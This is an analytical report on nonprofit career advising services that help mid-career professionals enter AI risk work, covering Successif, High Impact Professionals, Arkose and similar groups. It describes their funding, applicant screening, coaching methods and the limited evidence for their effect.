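# Career Advising and Placement Services for Experienced Professionals Entering AI Risk Work

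## What these services are and where they came from

A few nonprofits help people with established careers find paid work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Two of them specialize in experienced applicants. Successif started in 2022 and now concentrates on AI, while High Impact Professionals (HIP) helps people into any cause it considers important. Between them they offer one-to-one advice, group programs, a searchable list of candidates and introductions to employers, all free to the applicant. Both grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do good, and most of their funding has come from the movement too.

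AI risk work means paid work intended to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of powerful systems or using them for attacks. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the main kinds, including technical safety research, governance and policy, security, hardware, and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training more people for the others). Many of the jobs involve no research. Openings that Wandia Musyimi posted in 2026 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, included jobs for research scientists to study the inner workings of AI models at $100,000 to $250,000, a recruitment specialist at £55,000 to £75,000, and a finance associate to keep the books of nonprofits.

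The employers include AI companies, government bodies, universities, think tanks and many small nonprofits. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the AI risk course provider BlueDot Impact, describes groups of fewer than 50 people that cannot match big technology companies on pay. These groups look for candidates who have thought seriously about AI risk and can explain in their own words why the work matters. Recruiters call this quality "mission alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI models.

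Defining these services by their purpose leaves open whether the work actually helps. The question came up when Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that trains newcomers to AI safety, announced a large grant. One commenter worried that people trained for safety work would end up helping AI companies move faster. A university organizer replied that safety is so neglected that accidentally training one capabilities researcher (someone who makes AI more powerful) for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that if the present pace of progress takes nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and safety researchers are the ones in short supply, then training equal numbers of both could speed AI up. No career service can settle this, but each has to take a side when it decides whether a job at an AI company counts as a success.

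### Why start a service for experienced people

The original complaint was about 80,000 Hours, the best-known source of career advice in the effective altruism (EA) movement. Critics thought most of its advice suited students and recent graduates. One EA Forum post made the point in its title, *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h*, since someone halfway through a career has only about half the hours left. A co-founder of HIP commented that others had suggested the same idea, even under the same "40K" name. *Mid-career people*, a 2022 post, urged its writer's 2018 self to quit and do EA work, arguing that skilled people could find enjoyable, well-paid and very useful jobs there. By late June 2022, its writer and Claire Boine had put up a website where the two of them offered career advice to mid-career people.

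In its June 2023 introduction, Successif said that some mid-career and senior professionals already shared EA's values but were not working on EA's causes because they lacked information, held misconceptions or faced personal obstacles. Successif defines mid-career as starting at about five years of work experience. Most of the obstacles it listed, such as losing a salary, moving a family or dropping back to a junior role, don't apply to a 22-year-old. It also mentioned people in fields close to AI who did not know they could be useful without a background in machine learning.

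That October Successif added an AI-specific argument that if dangerous systems might arrive soon, the field needs people who can start without years of further study. Experienced people can also manage staff, bring their own networks and mentor junior people already in the field.

The claim that public advice neglected older people seems right, though some of them were getting advice privately, from professional contacts and at the movement's conferences. The 2023 posts don't estimate how many suitable people the existing services were missing, so the evidence for the size of the gap is the founders' impressions and the number of people who turned up. The argument that experienced hires contribute sooner has weakened since then. Kairos once estimated that its most promising early-career participants would take one to three years to make a real contribution, and it considered redirecting much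 of its work for that reason. By 2026 its estimate was five to nine months. That is Kairos's own figure and covers only its top participants (roughly the best tenth, for its research program), so it is weak evidence about the typical graduate. The argument that experienced people can manage and mentor holds up better, because a new graduate can't have ten years of experience running teams, however fast they learn.

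### Successif

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder and changed its name within about a year. At first it covered AI safety and governance, biological risks, nuclear risk, climate change, animal welfare, and global health and development. It offered one-to-one mentoring, workshops, peer support groups and some job matching. It also ran workshops for women, whom its advisers had often seen apply for jobs below their level.

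Early demand for advising extended beyond AI. When a commenter asked where its lessons came from, Successif gave figures for 102 former advisees, who could choose more than one area of interest when they applied. Of these, 44 had expressed interest in global health and development, 38 in AI safety, 22 in animal welfare, 17 in biological risks, 11 in climate change and 2 in nuclear risk.

In October 2023 Successif launched an AI program alongside its general one and began giving one-to-one sessions primarily to the AI program's participants, with some exceptions. People interested in other causes kept access to peer support and group coaching. Successif said it might refer them to other organizations, since more services for mid-career people had appeared by then. The new priority did not cover the most popular interest among those 102 early advisees, and 64 of them would have fallen outside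 it based on the interests they ticked on their forms. The true number is probably smaller, because Successif's advising included sessions on which cause to choose and some people would have moved toward AI.

The change lasted. EA Forum's *Successif*, a short profile last edited in October 2024, still describes general help with "high-impact work", with a special focus on AI safety, and mentions a concierge service for senior people. *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with advisers from four career organizations, describes Successif's work more narrowly, as guidance for experienced professionals who want to work on technical AI risk or on AI governance and policy. By July 2025, according to Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, its team had held over 400 advising sessions with more than 200 people.

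More recently Successif has expanded beyond moving people into AI risk work and started serving people already in the field. In 2025 it won funding for RAISEimpact, a consulting program for leaders of AI safety organizations, and in 2026 it offered a free 17-week course. According to *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, the course teaches professionals in AI safety and policy how to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy, and each participant finishes a capstone project and writes an op-ed. The October 2023 plans had already included self-guided training in policy and media advocacy for working researchers as well as newcomers.

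Successif was still active in 2026, but its current leadership is harder to establish. Claire Boine was its public voice for years. The four Successif posts on the EA Forum's list, dated June 2023 to July 2025, all came from the account ClaireB. The notice for the 2026 fellowship does not list a director. SteadRise, a newer organization with almost the same purpose, was hiring an executive team in mid-2026. It describes its job as finding and supporting the experienced talent that AI safety needs, and its notice for a *Director of Programs* offers £85,000 to £100,000. It is unclear whether the two organizations are connected.

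### High Impact Professionals

HIP originally aimed to help working professionals do good in their existing jobs, mainly by raising money for charity inside their companies. The co-founder who commented on the 40,000-hours post took occasional calls from mid-career people but said this was not a focus of the organization. High Impact Professionals (2024) later explained that HIP changed course because its staff, after trying several strategies, concluded that extra effort did more good when spent on moving people into new roles than on raising money.

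In 2023 it launched the two services it still runs. The Impact Accelerator Program (IAP) is a six-week cohort program in which participants plan a more useful career and start acting on the plan. The Talent Directory is a database of people open to being hired, which employers search directly.

The launch of High Impact Professionals (HIP) brought it into the same area of work as Successif, and the two discussed their similarities in public comments on Successif's June 2023 introduction. HIP saw decent overlap between its Impact Accelerator Program and Successif's peer support and work on personal barriers. It understood the main difference to be that Successif put most of its resources into AI and other long-term risks, while HIP was "cause neutral" and gave no cause priority. Successif replied that it did not yet know how the services would differ.

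High Impact Professionals (HIP) is cause-neutral, so a career transition it reports may have nothing to do with AI. Its published total of more than 140 career changes is therefore not a count of people entering AI risk work. HIP uses "career transition" to mean a move into a role it judges to be high-impact, and it also counts founding a charity or starting a company in order to give away the proceeds. Its examples of where participants have gone include GiveWell, which recommends charities; Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found them; and Malaria Consortium. The only AI organization among the examples is MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

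Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, has a doctorate in mathematics and has worked in software engineering and negotiation consulting. In October 2026, HIP had a team of five and was hiring to reach about 14 within two years and support hundreds of career transitions a year. A new operations director would begin by setting up HIP as an independent nonprofit, which suggests that it still operates legally under another organization.

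### The neighboring services

80,000 Hours has also moved considerably toward AI careers. In September 2026 its website listed them in the main menu beside its general career guide, and loss of control over AI headed its list of the world's problems, with global health and climate change further down. An experienced lawyer or engineer who already wants to work on AI now finds far more there than in 2022. But the site sorts its advice by problem and type of work rather than career stage, so its change in subject is clearer than any change in audience. Its headhunting team, which looks for candidates to fill specific posts for employers, is probably the most relevant part for experienced people, since an employer can ask for someone with a track record.

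Impact Ops runs recruitment rounds for AI safety organizations, so candidates deal with it more as a recruiter than as an adviser. It also does finance work for nonprofits in Britain and the United States.

Arkose sought out experienced machine learning professionals and talked with them one to one about moving into technical safety research. It closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

Kairos, founded in mid-2024, mostly serves young people. It supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large research training program. But in 2026 it announced plans to run workshops for mid-career people and began piloting Talent Commons, a database that organizations use to share information about promising candidates.

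### Who pays

The main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It first funded Successif in February 2023, and it reports that its two early grants totaled $778,570, for career advice that helps experienced professionals "have a higher impact". In 2024 it granted $1,149,000 over two years, this time describing Successif as a service for people moving into work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving Open Philanthropy advises, records a $227,000 grant for RAISEimpact. These grants total about $2.15 million.

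All of this funding came from the part of Open Philanthropy concerned with global catastrophic risks. Successif's AI program came eight months after the first grant, so the funder may have steered Successif toward AI. The timing also fits Successif's own explanation, which was the pace of AI progress and growing political interest. In June 2023 Successif was already asking readers to fund an AI track.

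Open Philanthropy made HIP's two-year grant from a different budget, a program for improving the lives of people and animals. By March 2025 the program had committed $28 million, about 13% of it to three career organizations. Its staff were impressed with the track records of all three but thought it too early to say how the grants had gone. So HIP's grant was not made with AI in mind, which is one more reason to expect its placements to be spread across causes.

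According to the same account, the program was the largest funder of most of its grantees, and most of them would probably have to shrink or close without it. Career organizations can raise a little from people who have been through their programs, but the staff doubted that they could raise much outside EA. The services are free for applicants, so they have no fee income from them. Arkose had applied to every major funder interested in building up the AI safety field, and got little feedback and often none.

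The account covers only HIP's program, and Successif may have other donors. But a two-year grant from 2024 runs out in 2026, and the size of any renewal will be a strong sign of how much the funder values experienced people. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Kairos, which works mainly with people at the start of their careers, was $50 million over two years, more than twenty times the sum of all four grants to Successif.

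## How applicants are screened

Advice from these services is free, and advisers have time for only a limited number of calls, so someone has to decide who gets one. Successif and HIP's cohort program screen applications against criteria. HIP's Talent Directory lets people list themselves and leaves the screening to employers. Arkose wrote to many of the people it wanted to talk to without waiting for them to apply.

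### Applying against criteria

When Successif introduced itself in 2023, it asked readers to refer people who met four criteria: five or more years of professional experience, "competent and promising", "proto-aligned", and a "proto-understanding of existential risks". The experience requirement is easy to check from a résumé and excludes recent graduates, but a 28-year-old analyst and a retired general can both meet it. "Competent and promising" requires judging both how good someone is at their present job and how well they would do in a field they have never worked in. A résumé is much better evidence of how good they are at their present job.

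Successif did not define the other two phrases. "Proto" presumably means early or partial, so a proto-aligned person would lean toward the movement's concerns without accepting all of them. Someone with a proto-understanding would know roughly what an existential risk is (a threat that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future) and why people think AI might be one. This is a sensible standard for a service that wants to bring in outsiders, since requiring full conviction would exclude many of them. But a partly formed view is hard to judge from a form, and in the same post Successif asked the public for ideas on better screening.

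The process looks more settled in Successif's *Application Scorer*, an undated advert for a part-time contractor at $30 an hour. The contractor rates each application on a weighted scorecard, flags dealbreakers and borderline cases, and recommends an advising track. Someone who has taken a course in AI safety could do the job. The work takes two to three hours a week. If each application takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the contractor would score 12 to 18 a week at $5 each.

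Successif wants a quick turnaround and high "inter-rater reliability", meaning that different people scoring the same application reach about the same score. Reliability is useful, but scorers can agree on a scorecard that favors the wrong people. To check whether its scorecard does this, Successif would have to compare old scores with what applicants went on to do, and the advert does not mention doing so.

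How selective a service is also depends on its capacity. A Successif staff member wrote in a forum comment that the organization had expanded and was "currently admitting a high rate of applicants". An applicant Successif turned away in a busy month might have got in a few months later.

80,000 Hours sets no minimum experience in its published criteria for one-to-one advising, but it expects applicants to know some of the ideas already. According to *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, it looks for people who make social impact a main career goal, think about it analytically, know the basics of its career guide, want to work on its priority problems (AI above all) and could excel in a demanding career. Its *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* adds a reading list, with books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and encourages people to apply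 once they have finished a few items. A hospital manager who has just started worrying about AI would probably fit Successif's wording better.

The cohort program run by High Impact Professionals (HIP) has the loosest rules. It is for mid-career or senior professionals who share effective altruism's outlook, do not currently work at a high-impact organization and have thought about how to do the most good. HIP calls these guidelines and tells people who don't fit them to apply anyway if they think they would benefit. The time commitment probably screens out some people, since the six weeks of individual work and group sessions take 21 to 27 hours. HIP's announcement for the round that began in October 2026 reports 569 participants over the first nine rounds but not the number of applicants, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from it.

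Lateral Workshop, a newer program, has been more open about its numbers. It invited experienced professionals to Berkeley for three days in September 2026 and covered their travel, meals and accommodation. It asked for clear signs of competence in the applicant's current career, a desire to improve the world, and a working knowledge of AI safety, for instance from a course or from following the field's blogs. More than 700 people applied, and the organizers rejected most of them even after adding places.

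In *Lateral Workshop Applications*, Jacob Brinton wrote that the most common failing by far among rejected applicants was not having absorbed the field's priorities. Nearly everyone who could state those priorities clearly got an interview. Brinton also wanted "costly signals of commitment", such as having started a Saturday reading group or taken time off work to study.

In its announcement, Lateral criticized AI safety employers for leaning too heavily on insider signals, which go along with good work without necessarily causing it, and listed lack of free time among the barriers that experienced people face. Yet its screening rewarded people who knew the insiders' priorities and had spent their free time on them. The organizers can fairly reply that three days is too short to start from nothing, and Brinton did mark down people who seemed to be guessing at the correct answers. Still, the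 screening puts people with less free time, such as many parents, at a disadvantage.

Applications written by language models did consistently worse at Lateral, which discouraged them without banning them. Brinton's reason is that language models make everyone sound and reason alike. That seems right for most applicants, but discouraging their use could be hard on people working in a second language. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who entered the field after fifteen years of editorial work in Russian-language media and found that the existing routes seemed designed for younger, more academic people. The post opens with a disclosure that Claude helped with the translation. A reviewer wary of machine-sounding prose might well mark down a similar application from the same person.

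### Listing everyone

HIP's directory avoids most of these judgments by letting people sign up. By June 2023 it held over 750 professionals, and more than 100 organizations were using it to look for staff. Adding a name takes HIP very little work, and nobody has to be rejected. But employers learn almost nothing from seeing someone on the list, so HIP later adds one mark to the profiles of people who have completed the cohort program and another to those of Top Candidates, whom employers recommend.

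Talent Commons, the database that Kairos is piloting, will contain only people who have already been through a selection process. According to Generator Residency's *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer*, a round-up of projects from a three-month program that Kairos helps run, programs and employers contribute data on their applicants and participants, with consent, and can search everyone else's. One program could then invite someone who narrowly missed a place at another. But Lateral's organizers already describe a field so insular that a person rejected by one employer is likely to be rejected by others. If programs and employers all read the same records, one reviewer's mistake could hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere.

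### Arkose and direct outreach

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. It found 179 of them (58%) by emailing people whose work had been accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. It emailed only those it thought a call would help most.

People who apply to Successif have shown interest, so its scorer has to assess whether they are any good. Conference reviewers had already done much of that assessment for Arkose, which could use the call to find out whether the person cared about AI risk.

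Arkose's main result was that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback (about 162 of 311), and about 126 of them said yes, which is roughly 40% of everyone Arkose spoke to. If everyone who didn't respond would also have said yes, the figure would be 88%. The true figure is somewhere between 40% and 88%, and probably well short of 88%, because people who get nothing out of a call are less likely to fill in a form about it.

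Even 40% would be impressive for one conversation, often with a stranger who had sent an unsolicited email. But Arkose collected the answers immediately after the call, before people had time to act on any intention they reported. One commenter on the closure announcement asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research among the people it called, either of which would be much stronger evidence than the survey.

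Arkose closed after a year of unsuccessful funding applications rather than reshape itself to suit funders. When asked why funders had turned it down despite the survey, its representative could only guess that they worried poor outreach might make senior people less interested in AI safety.

If that was the reason, the worry is reasonable. Someone who applies for advice is at least curious already, but a well-known researcher whose first contact with AI safety is an unconvincing phone call may dismiss the whole subject and tell colleagues so. The survey can't rule this out, because people annoyed by a call would be the least likely to answer. Another commenter thought Arkose had been doing a good job and knew of no other organization filling its niche. Arkose still believed in direct outreach and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try it.

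### Should it be hard to get in?

In 2026 Sophie Kim proposed on the EA Forum that the field recruit experienced people in much this way, with a workshop in place of the phone call. Organizers would invite people with strong track records to a short event meant to persuade them that AI safety is worth a career change. The organizers would then help convinced participants apply for transition grants and find suitable roles. Kim objects that existing fellowships suit people at the start of a career, because an established professional has to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month program that may lead nowhere.

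The model was Praxis, a weekend event for champion debaters planned for August 2026. Its organizers took no applications and chose whom to invite from competition results. Forty people were due to attend, half of them national champions from 2009 to 2026. Some of the recent winners were probably still students, so Praxis is a better test of recruiting by track record than of recruiting experienced professionals. Debating is also an odd track record to choose. One commenter worried that brilliant debaters would "very persuasively" talk the field into the wrong strategy.

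Kim's piece begins with people who want to work in AI safety and can't get in, but its remedy mostly reaches successful people who have never tried. When a reader named Craig pointed out what the piece left out, Kim agreed that the argument had been confusing and suggested running some workshops by invitation and others with ordinary applications. Kim also conceded that the plan doesn't help people held back by pay or by the shortage of remote jobs.

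Another reader, whom Kim addresses as Chris, was more skeptical of the whole aim. Chris argued that the difficulty of getting in is partly useful because it filters for committed people. Someone who gives up a good salary for an uncertain job in a strange field has shown that they care about it. Chris doubted that organizers could tell in advance who shared the field's values, and warned against removing obstacles without first understanding what they were for. But Chris conceded that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were.

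Kim replied that headhunting leaves the filter in place, because changing careers is still a big decision and a respected professional has no reason to join a field they don't care about. Those who aren't convinced will stay where they are, "so no harm done".

The concession about families weakens the case for the filter more than Chris allowed. A filter for commitment only works if it is harder on uncommitted people than on committed ones, and a year of low or uncertain income is hardest on people with children, debts or little savings. A mildly interested person with a rich spouse gets through easily. Part of the argument still holds, because many AI safety organizations depend on a few donors and their jobs are insecure, so the field needs people who can live with that. This supports being frank about the risk, and perhaps preferring people who accept it, but not leaving applicants unpaid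 and uninformed as a test of character.

It is also too hasty to say that no harm is done. Arkose guessed that its funders thought a bad first approach does harm. Kim's plan also assumes that people will turn down jobs they don't believe in. This is probably true of someone who would take a pay cut to join a small nonprofit, but much less so of someone whose offer from an AI company pays more than their old job.

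### How selection shapes the results

A service's choice of applicants affects the results it reports, even if its advice stays the same. Suppose two services each take 100 people. The first picks applicants who are already nearly employable, 40 of whom would find AI risk work without help. The second picks applicants who are further from employable, 10 of whom would. If advice gets five more people into AI risk work at the first service and ten more at the second, the first will report 45 transitions and the second 20. The second service caused twice as many transitions, but a funder who compares only the totals would favor the first.

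Most of the criteria above push a service toward the first pattern. Competence, knowledge of the field and evidence of commitment make someone a good advisee, and employers look for them too. Some organizations try to select for benefit instead. 80,000 Hours says it wants "the people we can most help", and Lateral passed over some promising applicants because it thought it could do more for others. That is the right aim, but it requires guessing how each applicant would fare with and without the program.

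Self-selection also continues after applicants are accepted. Successif has observed that its most successful advisees are proactive, open about their difficulties and clear about what they need. It offers this as a tip for getting the most out of advising. That may be good advice, but proactive people also tend to do better in a job search without an adviser.

Figures from High Impact Professionals (HIP) show how hard it is to judge from outside how selective a program is. *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* reported that 38 of 143 participants (27%) had moved into high-impact careers after four rounds of HIP's cohort program. HIP later reported 79 of 359 (22%) after seven rounds and 97 of 569 (17%) after nine. Average intake grew from about 36 people a round in the first four rounds to about 105 in the last two. HIP may have become less selective as it expanded, or the newest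 participants, who make up more than a third of the total, may not have had time to change jobs. Running totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but results for each round at a fixed point, such as a year after it ended, would help considerably.

The people a service nearly accepted would make a better comparison. Successif scores its applicants, so it could follow up those just above and just below whatever cutoff it uses, who should be much alike apart from the advising. Lateral could do something similar with the strong candidates it had no room for. The groups would be small, especially at a service that admits most applicants, but emailing rejected applicants a year later to ask where they work would take little effort.

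## What coaching consists of and what is known of its effect

Applicants who pass the screening have a series of private conversations at Successif or spend six weeks in a small online group at HIP. Both services provide information about jobs, but they spend much of the time building participants' confidence, helping them plan and helping them keep making progress.

### Successif's advising, from first call to offer

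Successif matches each advisee with a mentor who suits their needs and background. They hold one-to-one calls throughout the career move, which may take weeks or months. Successif has publicly described what these calls include but has given no fixed order, because advisers adapt them to each person.

Advisers and advisees usually have to settle on a direction in the early calls. Successif uses ikigai, a Japanese word for a reason for living, which career advisers turn into four questions about what a person loves, what they are good at, what someone would pay them for, and what the world needs. The aim is to find work that answers all four. Since Successif now concentrates on AI, most advisees have presumably answered the last question before the first call and still need to work out which kind of AI risk work suits them.

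For the question about skills, Successif uses the "aptitudes framework" of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky advises people to get very good at something useful and worry less about landing a specific job in a specific cause, since skills can transfer between causes. The adviser therefore tries to work out what the advisee already does unusually well and what they could learn to do unusually well. Clues include colleagues' feedback, whether the person enjoys the work, and whether they could keep it up for years.

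Under its framework, Successif sometimes recommends taking an intermediate job first. For example, it might help an advisee who isn't ready for a top AI auditing job into an ordinary auditing job, so that they are a strong candidate when the right opening appears. This is sensible career advice in general, but it fits poorly with Successif's own argument that the work is urgent. By July 2025 Successif was also warning that some advisees spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying, a habit it calls "productive procrastination". It would rather they replicate a research paper, write an op-ed, or do freelance work, so that employers have something to look at.

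Much of the advising consists of what Successif calls "giving permission". Advisers tell people that they may leave a corporate job, write to someone they admire, or turn down a job that collaborators are pushing them to take. Successif explains this through transactional analysis, a branch of psychology developed by Eric Berne, which holds that people absorb instructions from early childhood onward and keep obeying them as adults. For example, a child who is constantly shushed may become an adult who apologizes on entering a room.

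Even without the theory, permission might help someone who has thought about a move for three years. They may have already decided and only want a sensible outsider to agree. But Successif exists to move people into AI risk work, so its advisers are not neutral. An advisee with a mortgage and a doubtful spouse might be right to hesitate.

Once the direction is clear, the calls become more practical. The adviser comments on application materials, runs mock interviews, helps the advisee prepare for conferences and sets tasks to check on at the next call. Successif emphasizes meeting people, because hundreds of candidates, and sometimes over a thousand, apply for a single job. One advisee talked to about 100 people before a referral led to a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organizations that had not advertised for help, and was eventually invited to join the advisory board of an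 AI risk organization, a position that may be unpaid.

Advisers also prepare people for rejection. One successful advisee set a monthly target of five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Anyone can meet this target by sending enough applications and messages, whereas a target of one job offer depends on an employer.

Successif passes on job openings but doesn't apply on anyone's behalf or guarantee a result. Among the cases it describes, a school principal became a research manager at an AI governance think tank, a digital designer became a project director at an alignment organization, and an engineer received an offer in communications.

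The July 2025 totals, over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, average roughly two sessions per person. Successif describes an ongoing relationship, and some people no doubt have one, but for every advisee with six sessions there must be several with only one. Some of those had probably just started. Even so, advisees must do most of their networking, writing and applying without an adviser present.

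### The obstacles and the steps meant to remove them

Successif lists nineteen obstacles that hold experienced people back, from fear of a lower salary to not knowing how to sell themselves. It says that its program addresses them but doesn't pair each one with a service. Going by what the services do, the main pairs look like this:

| Obstacle | Successif's step | What the step can do |
|---|---|---|
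| Lower pay | One-to-one planning around the person's finances | Find the lowest salary they can accept; it can't raise an offer |
| Loss of seniority or autonomy | Aptitude assessment | Point them to roles that use their management experience |
| Relocation, especially with a family | One-to-one planning around family commitments | Narrow the search early; it can't make a job remote |
| Few contacts in the field | Networking advice, conference preparation, introductions | A great deal, if the person has time to meet people |
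| No credentials in the field | Side projects, volunteering, targeted courses | Produce something to show employers |
| Not knowing what jobs exist | Information from a mentor | Correct the belief that only programmers can help |
| Self-doubt | "Permission", peer support, confidence coaching | Get people to apply who otherwise wouldn't |
| Being out of practice at job hunting | Mock interviews, feedback on applications | Improve how they present themselves |

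Coaching can help most with the items in the lower half of the table. Employers mostly determine pay and location, and an adviser can only help someone decide whether to accept them.

Peer support is meant to ease the loneliness of changing careers. In 2023 Successif ran groups in which people making similar moves encouraged each other, and by 2025 it also offered a Discord community. An advisee who has just received a fourth rejection may get more from talking to someone who has had seven than from talking to a professional adviser.

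The women's leadership workshops deal with self-doubt and with applying below one's level. Successif noticed that women among its advisees often played down their accomplishments in interviews. Its preliminary evaluation found that the workshop had helped women describe their accomplishments better to employers, but included no figures. Advisers also encourage women who doubt their qualifications to apply anyway, since an employer won't select them if they are unqualified. That reasoning holds for the first few applications, but when a job attracts a thousand people, the employer also rejects many qualified applicants, and a woman who is rejected can't tell whether she was unqualified.

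### HIP's six-week program

High Impact Professionals (HIP) covers much of the same ground with groups. HIP says that participants in its Impact Accelerator Program spend two to three hours each week reading and doing tasks on their own, then meet online for an hour and a half. The main product is a written impact plan that sets out the paths open to the participant, their biggest uncertainties and their next steps. Participants should have started on the plan by the end of the program.

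In *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*, written for other organizers, Nina Friedrich (2025) described how the weeks fit together. Participants don't have to quit their jobs in the first week. Early tasks are small but visible to other people, such as adding a mission statement to a LinkedIn profile or writing to someone at an organization of interest. Later weeks build on earlier ones, partly so that participants lose out if they skip one. In the first session, participants talk privately in pairs. From the second week, they hold "mastermind" sessions, in which one person describes their biggest barrier and the others suggest ways around it. A weekly message also prompts participants to book a call with someone else in the program.

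Participants can also take a charitable giving pledge during the program. Friedrich's reason is that most job changes come months after the program ends, while a person can pledge right away. The pledge may feel odd to someone already worried about a pay cut.

Friedrich also thinks the quality of the group contributes to the program's effect. After week one, participants most often comment on how impressive the others are, and Friedrich's theory is that admitting weaker people would drive the strongest away. If so, HIP can't expand simply by lowering its admission standards. The theory is plausible for busy senior people, but HIP hasn't published dropout figures that would test it.

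Volunteers facilitate almost all the groups. According to High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*, a 2024 fundraising page, participants have two more group sessions after the six weeks, then monthly alumni meetings. HIP checks on each group after one month and two months, sends a survey at six months, and then sends reminders every half year. These follow-ups help HIP count its results and probably also nudge people whose plans have stalled.

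HIP has also tried a self-guided version without the group, the Career Impact Track, which gives participants the workbook, an accountability partner and a weekly nudge. High Impact Professionals (2025) reported 11 giving pledges from the pilot and no confirmed career transitions. The pilot ran alongside the most recent round of the main program, so participants had had little time to find a new job, and the lack of transitions is weak evidence that the format fails. In its year-end account for 2025, HIP described the track as a more scalable complement to the group program. In autumn 2026 it was hiring someone to create new routes into high-impact work, the first of which could be a self-guided program open to anyone.

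### One project manager, two services

A project manager with 15 years at a construction firm, a good salary and two children at school might worry about AI but assume the field only wants programmers.

An adviser at Successif might ask a construction manager what she is good at and learn that she has spent a decade getting contractors who dislike each other to finish on time. Successif gives a similar example of a project manager who keeps people focused and could make an organization that tests AI systems much more effective. The adviser explains what such organizations do, and the two work out what salary her family could live on and whether she would move, which rules out some jobs before she spends time on them. She wants to take a long machine learning course, but the adviser persuades her to take a short introductory one and run a free planning workshop for a small AI safety nonprofit.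 She does a mock interview, then a real one, but someone else gets the job. Months later, a person she met through the workshop may refer her for another post, or she may get no referral and stay in construction.

At HIP she joins a group that might include a nurse, a marketing director and a software engineer. In the first week she drafts a mission statement for LinkedIn and wonders how her boss will react. On her turn in the hot seat she brings up the pay cut, and the nurse, who took one years ago, describes how the family managed. That may help her more than anything an adviser could say. But perhaps nobody in the group knows what a project manager at an AI testing organization does all day, and she has to find out through calls with other participants. Because HIP favors no particular cause, the plan she has after six weeks may be to run logistics for a health charity.

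She could also do both, using the group to decide whether to move and the adviser to work out how. Neither service's published rules seem to forbid this.

### Staff time and scale

Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work helping animals, has published unusually clear figures on how much staff time advice takes. In 2021 it reported on one-to-one calls of about an hour and an online course of about nine weeks. The calls took about 15 weeks of full-time work to set up and run for 68 invited people, and the course took about 10 weeks for 161 people. At 40 hours a week, that is about nine hours of staff time per person for the calls and two and a half for the course. Each additional call took about two hours, including preparation and follow-up, while each additional course participant took almost no extra staff time.

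If Successif's sessions also take two hours of staff time each, the 400 it held over about three years took 800 hours, or 20 weeks' work for one person. The sessions can't have used up most of the team's time unless they need far more preparation than this estimate allows. Screening, matching people to openings and studying the job market must account for a good deal of the rest.

HIP's program costs more to expand than an online course because each group needs a live facilitator. In 2024 it asked donors for $30,000 to cover the staff costs of one round, when a round had about 50 people, or roughly $600 per participant. Its paid staff in 2025 was equivalent to 1.6 full-time people, and a little over 200 people took part in the year's three rounds. That allows at most about 14 paid hours per participant, and the actual figure was lower because the staff also ran the Talent Directory and the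 self-guided track. The program can run on so few paid hours because volunteers lead the groups. A facilitator with a group of six (the size is a guess) gives nine hours over the six weeks, none of which appears in HIP's budget.

The group format saves paid time mainly by having other people do the work, including the participants, who advise each other. High Impact Professionals (HIP) hasn't found a substitute for paid staff in choosing who gets in. In its autumn 2026 hiring notice for a manager to do this, HIP described selection as the step that currently limits how many people it can help.

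### What the services know about their own effect

Successif's 2023 account of obstacles and remedies drew on 102 former advisees, 43 of them women, in-depth interviews with 24, and a regular anonymous survey. These sources are a decent basis for a list of what people find hard, but they give little support to the claim that the interventions "have worked with surprising efficacy", because there was no comparison group of similar people who got no advice.

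The success stories from 2025 have a related problem. The advisee who held 100 conversations credits them in hindsight. Someone who held 100 conversations and got nowhere would be just as informative, but organizations rarely include such people in their examples.

A commenter on Successif's introduction who had worked in management training raised another difficulty. Participants would report that the coaching had changed their whole approach, but it was a constant struggle to establish whether they had become better managers. The commenter wrote that participants' reports and their actual improvement are obviously connected, but one may not predict the other. Academic research on advising has the same gap. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026), which is relevant to services that work by video call, pools 14 studies with 1,721 participants. Its outcomes are psychological,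 so it can't show whether people changed jobs.

### A randomized trial of advising calls

The closest controlled evidence comes from the same animal nonprofit, Animal Advocacy Careers, which ran separate randomized trials of its calls and its course and registered both in advance. Of the 134 people who applied for a call, it invited 68 at random and told the others that it couldn't offer them one. 62 calls took place. Of the 321 people who applied for the course, 161 got an invitation, 120 completed at least a tenth of it and 42 finished. Six months after they applied, the organization sent all applicants a survey about their attitudes, career plans, career-related actions and expected impact.

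People the organization invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on career-related actions. The share who reported a new role that they thought would help them help animals was about ten percentage points higher, as was the share who reported several in-depth conversations about their careers. They rated their own impact 0.48 points higher, roughly a quarter of a step on the answer scale. The course improved career plans more than actions, raising the career-plan score by 0.67 points. Neither service changed attitudes much.

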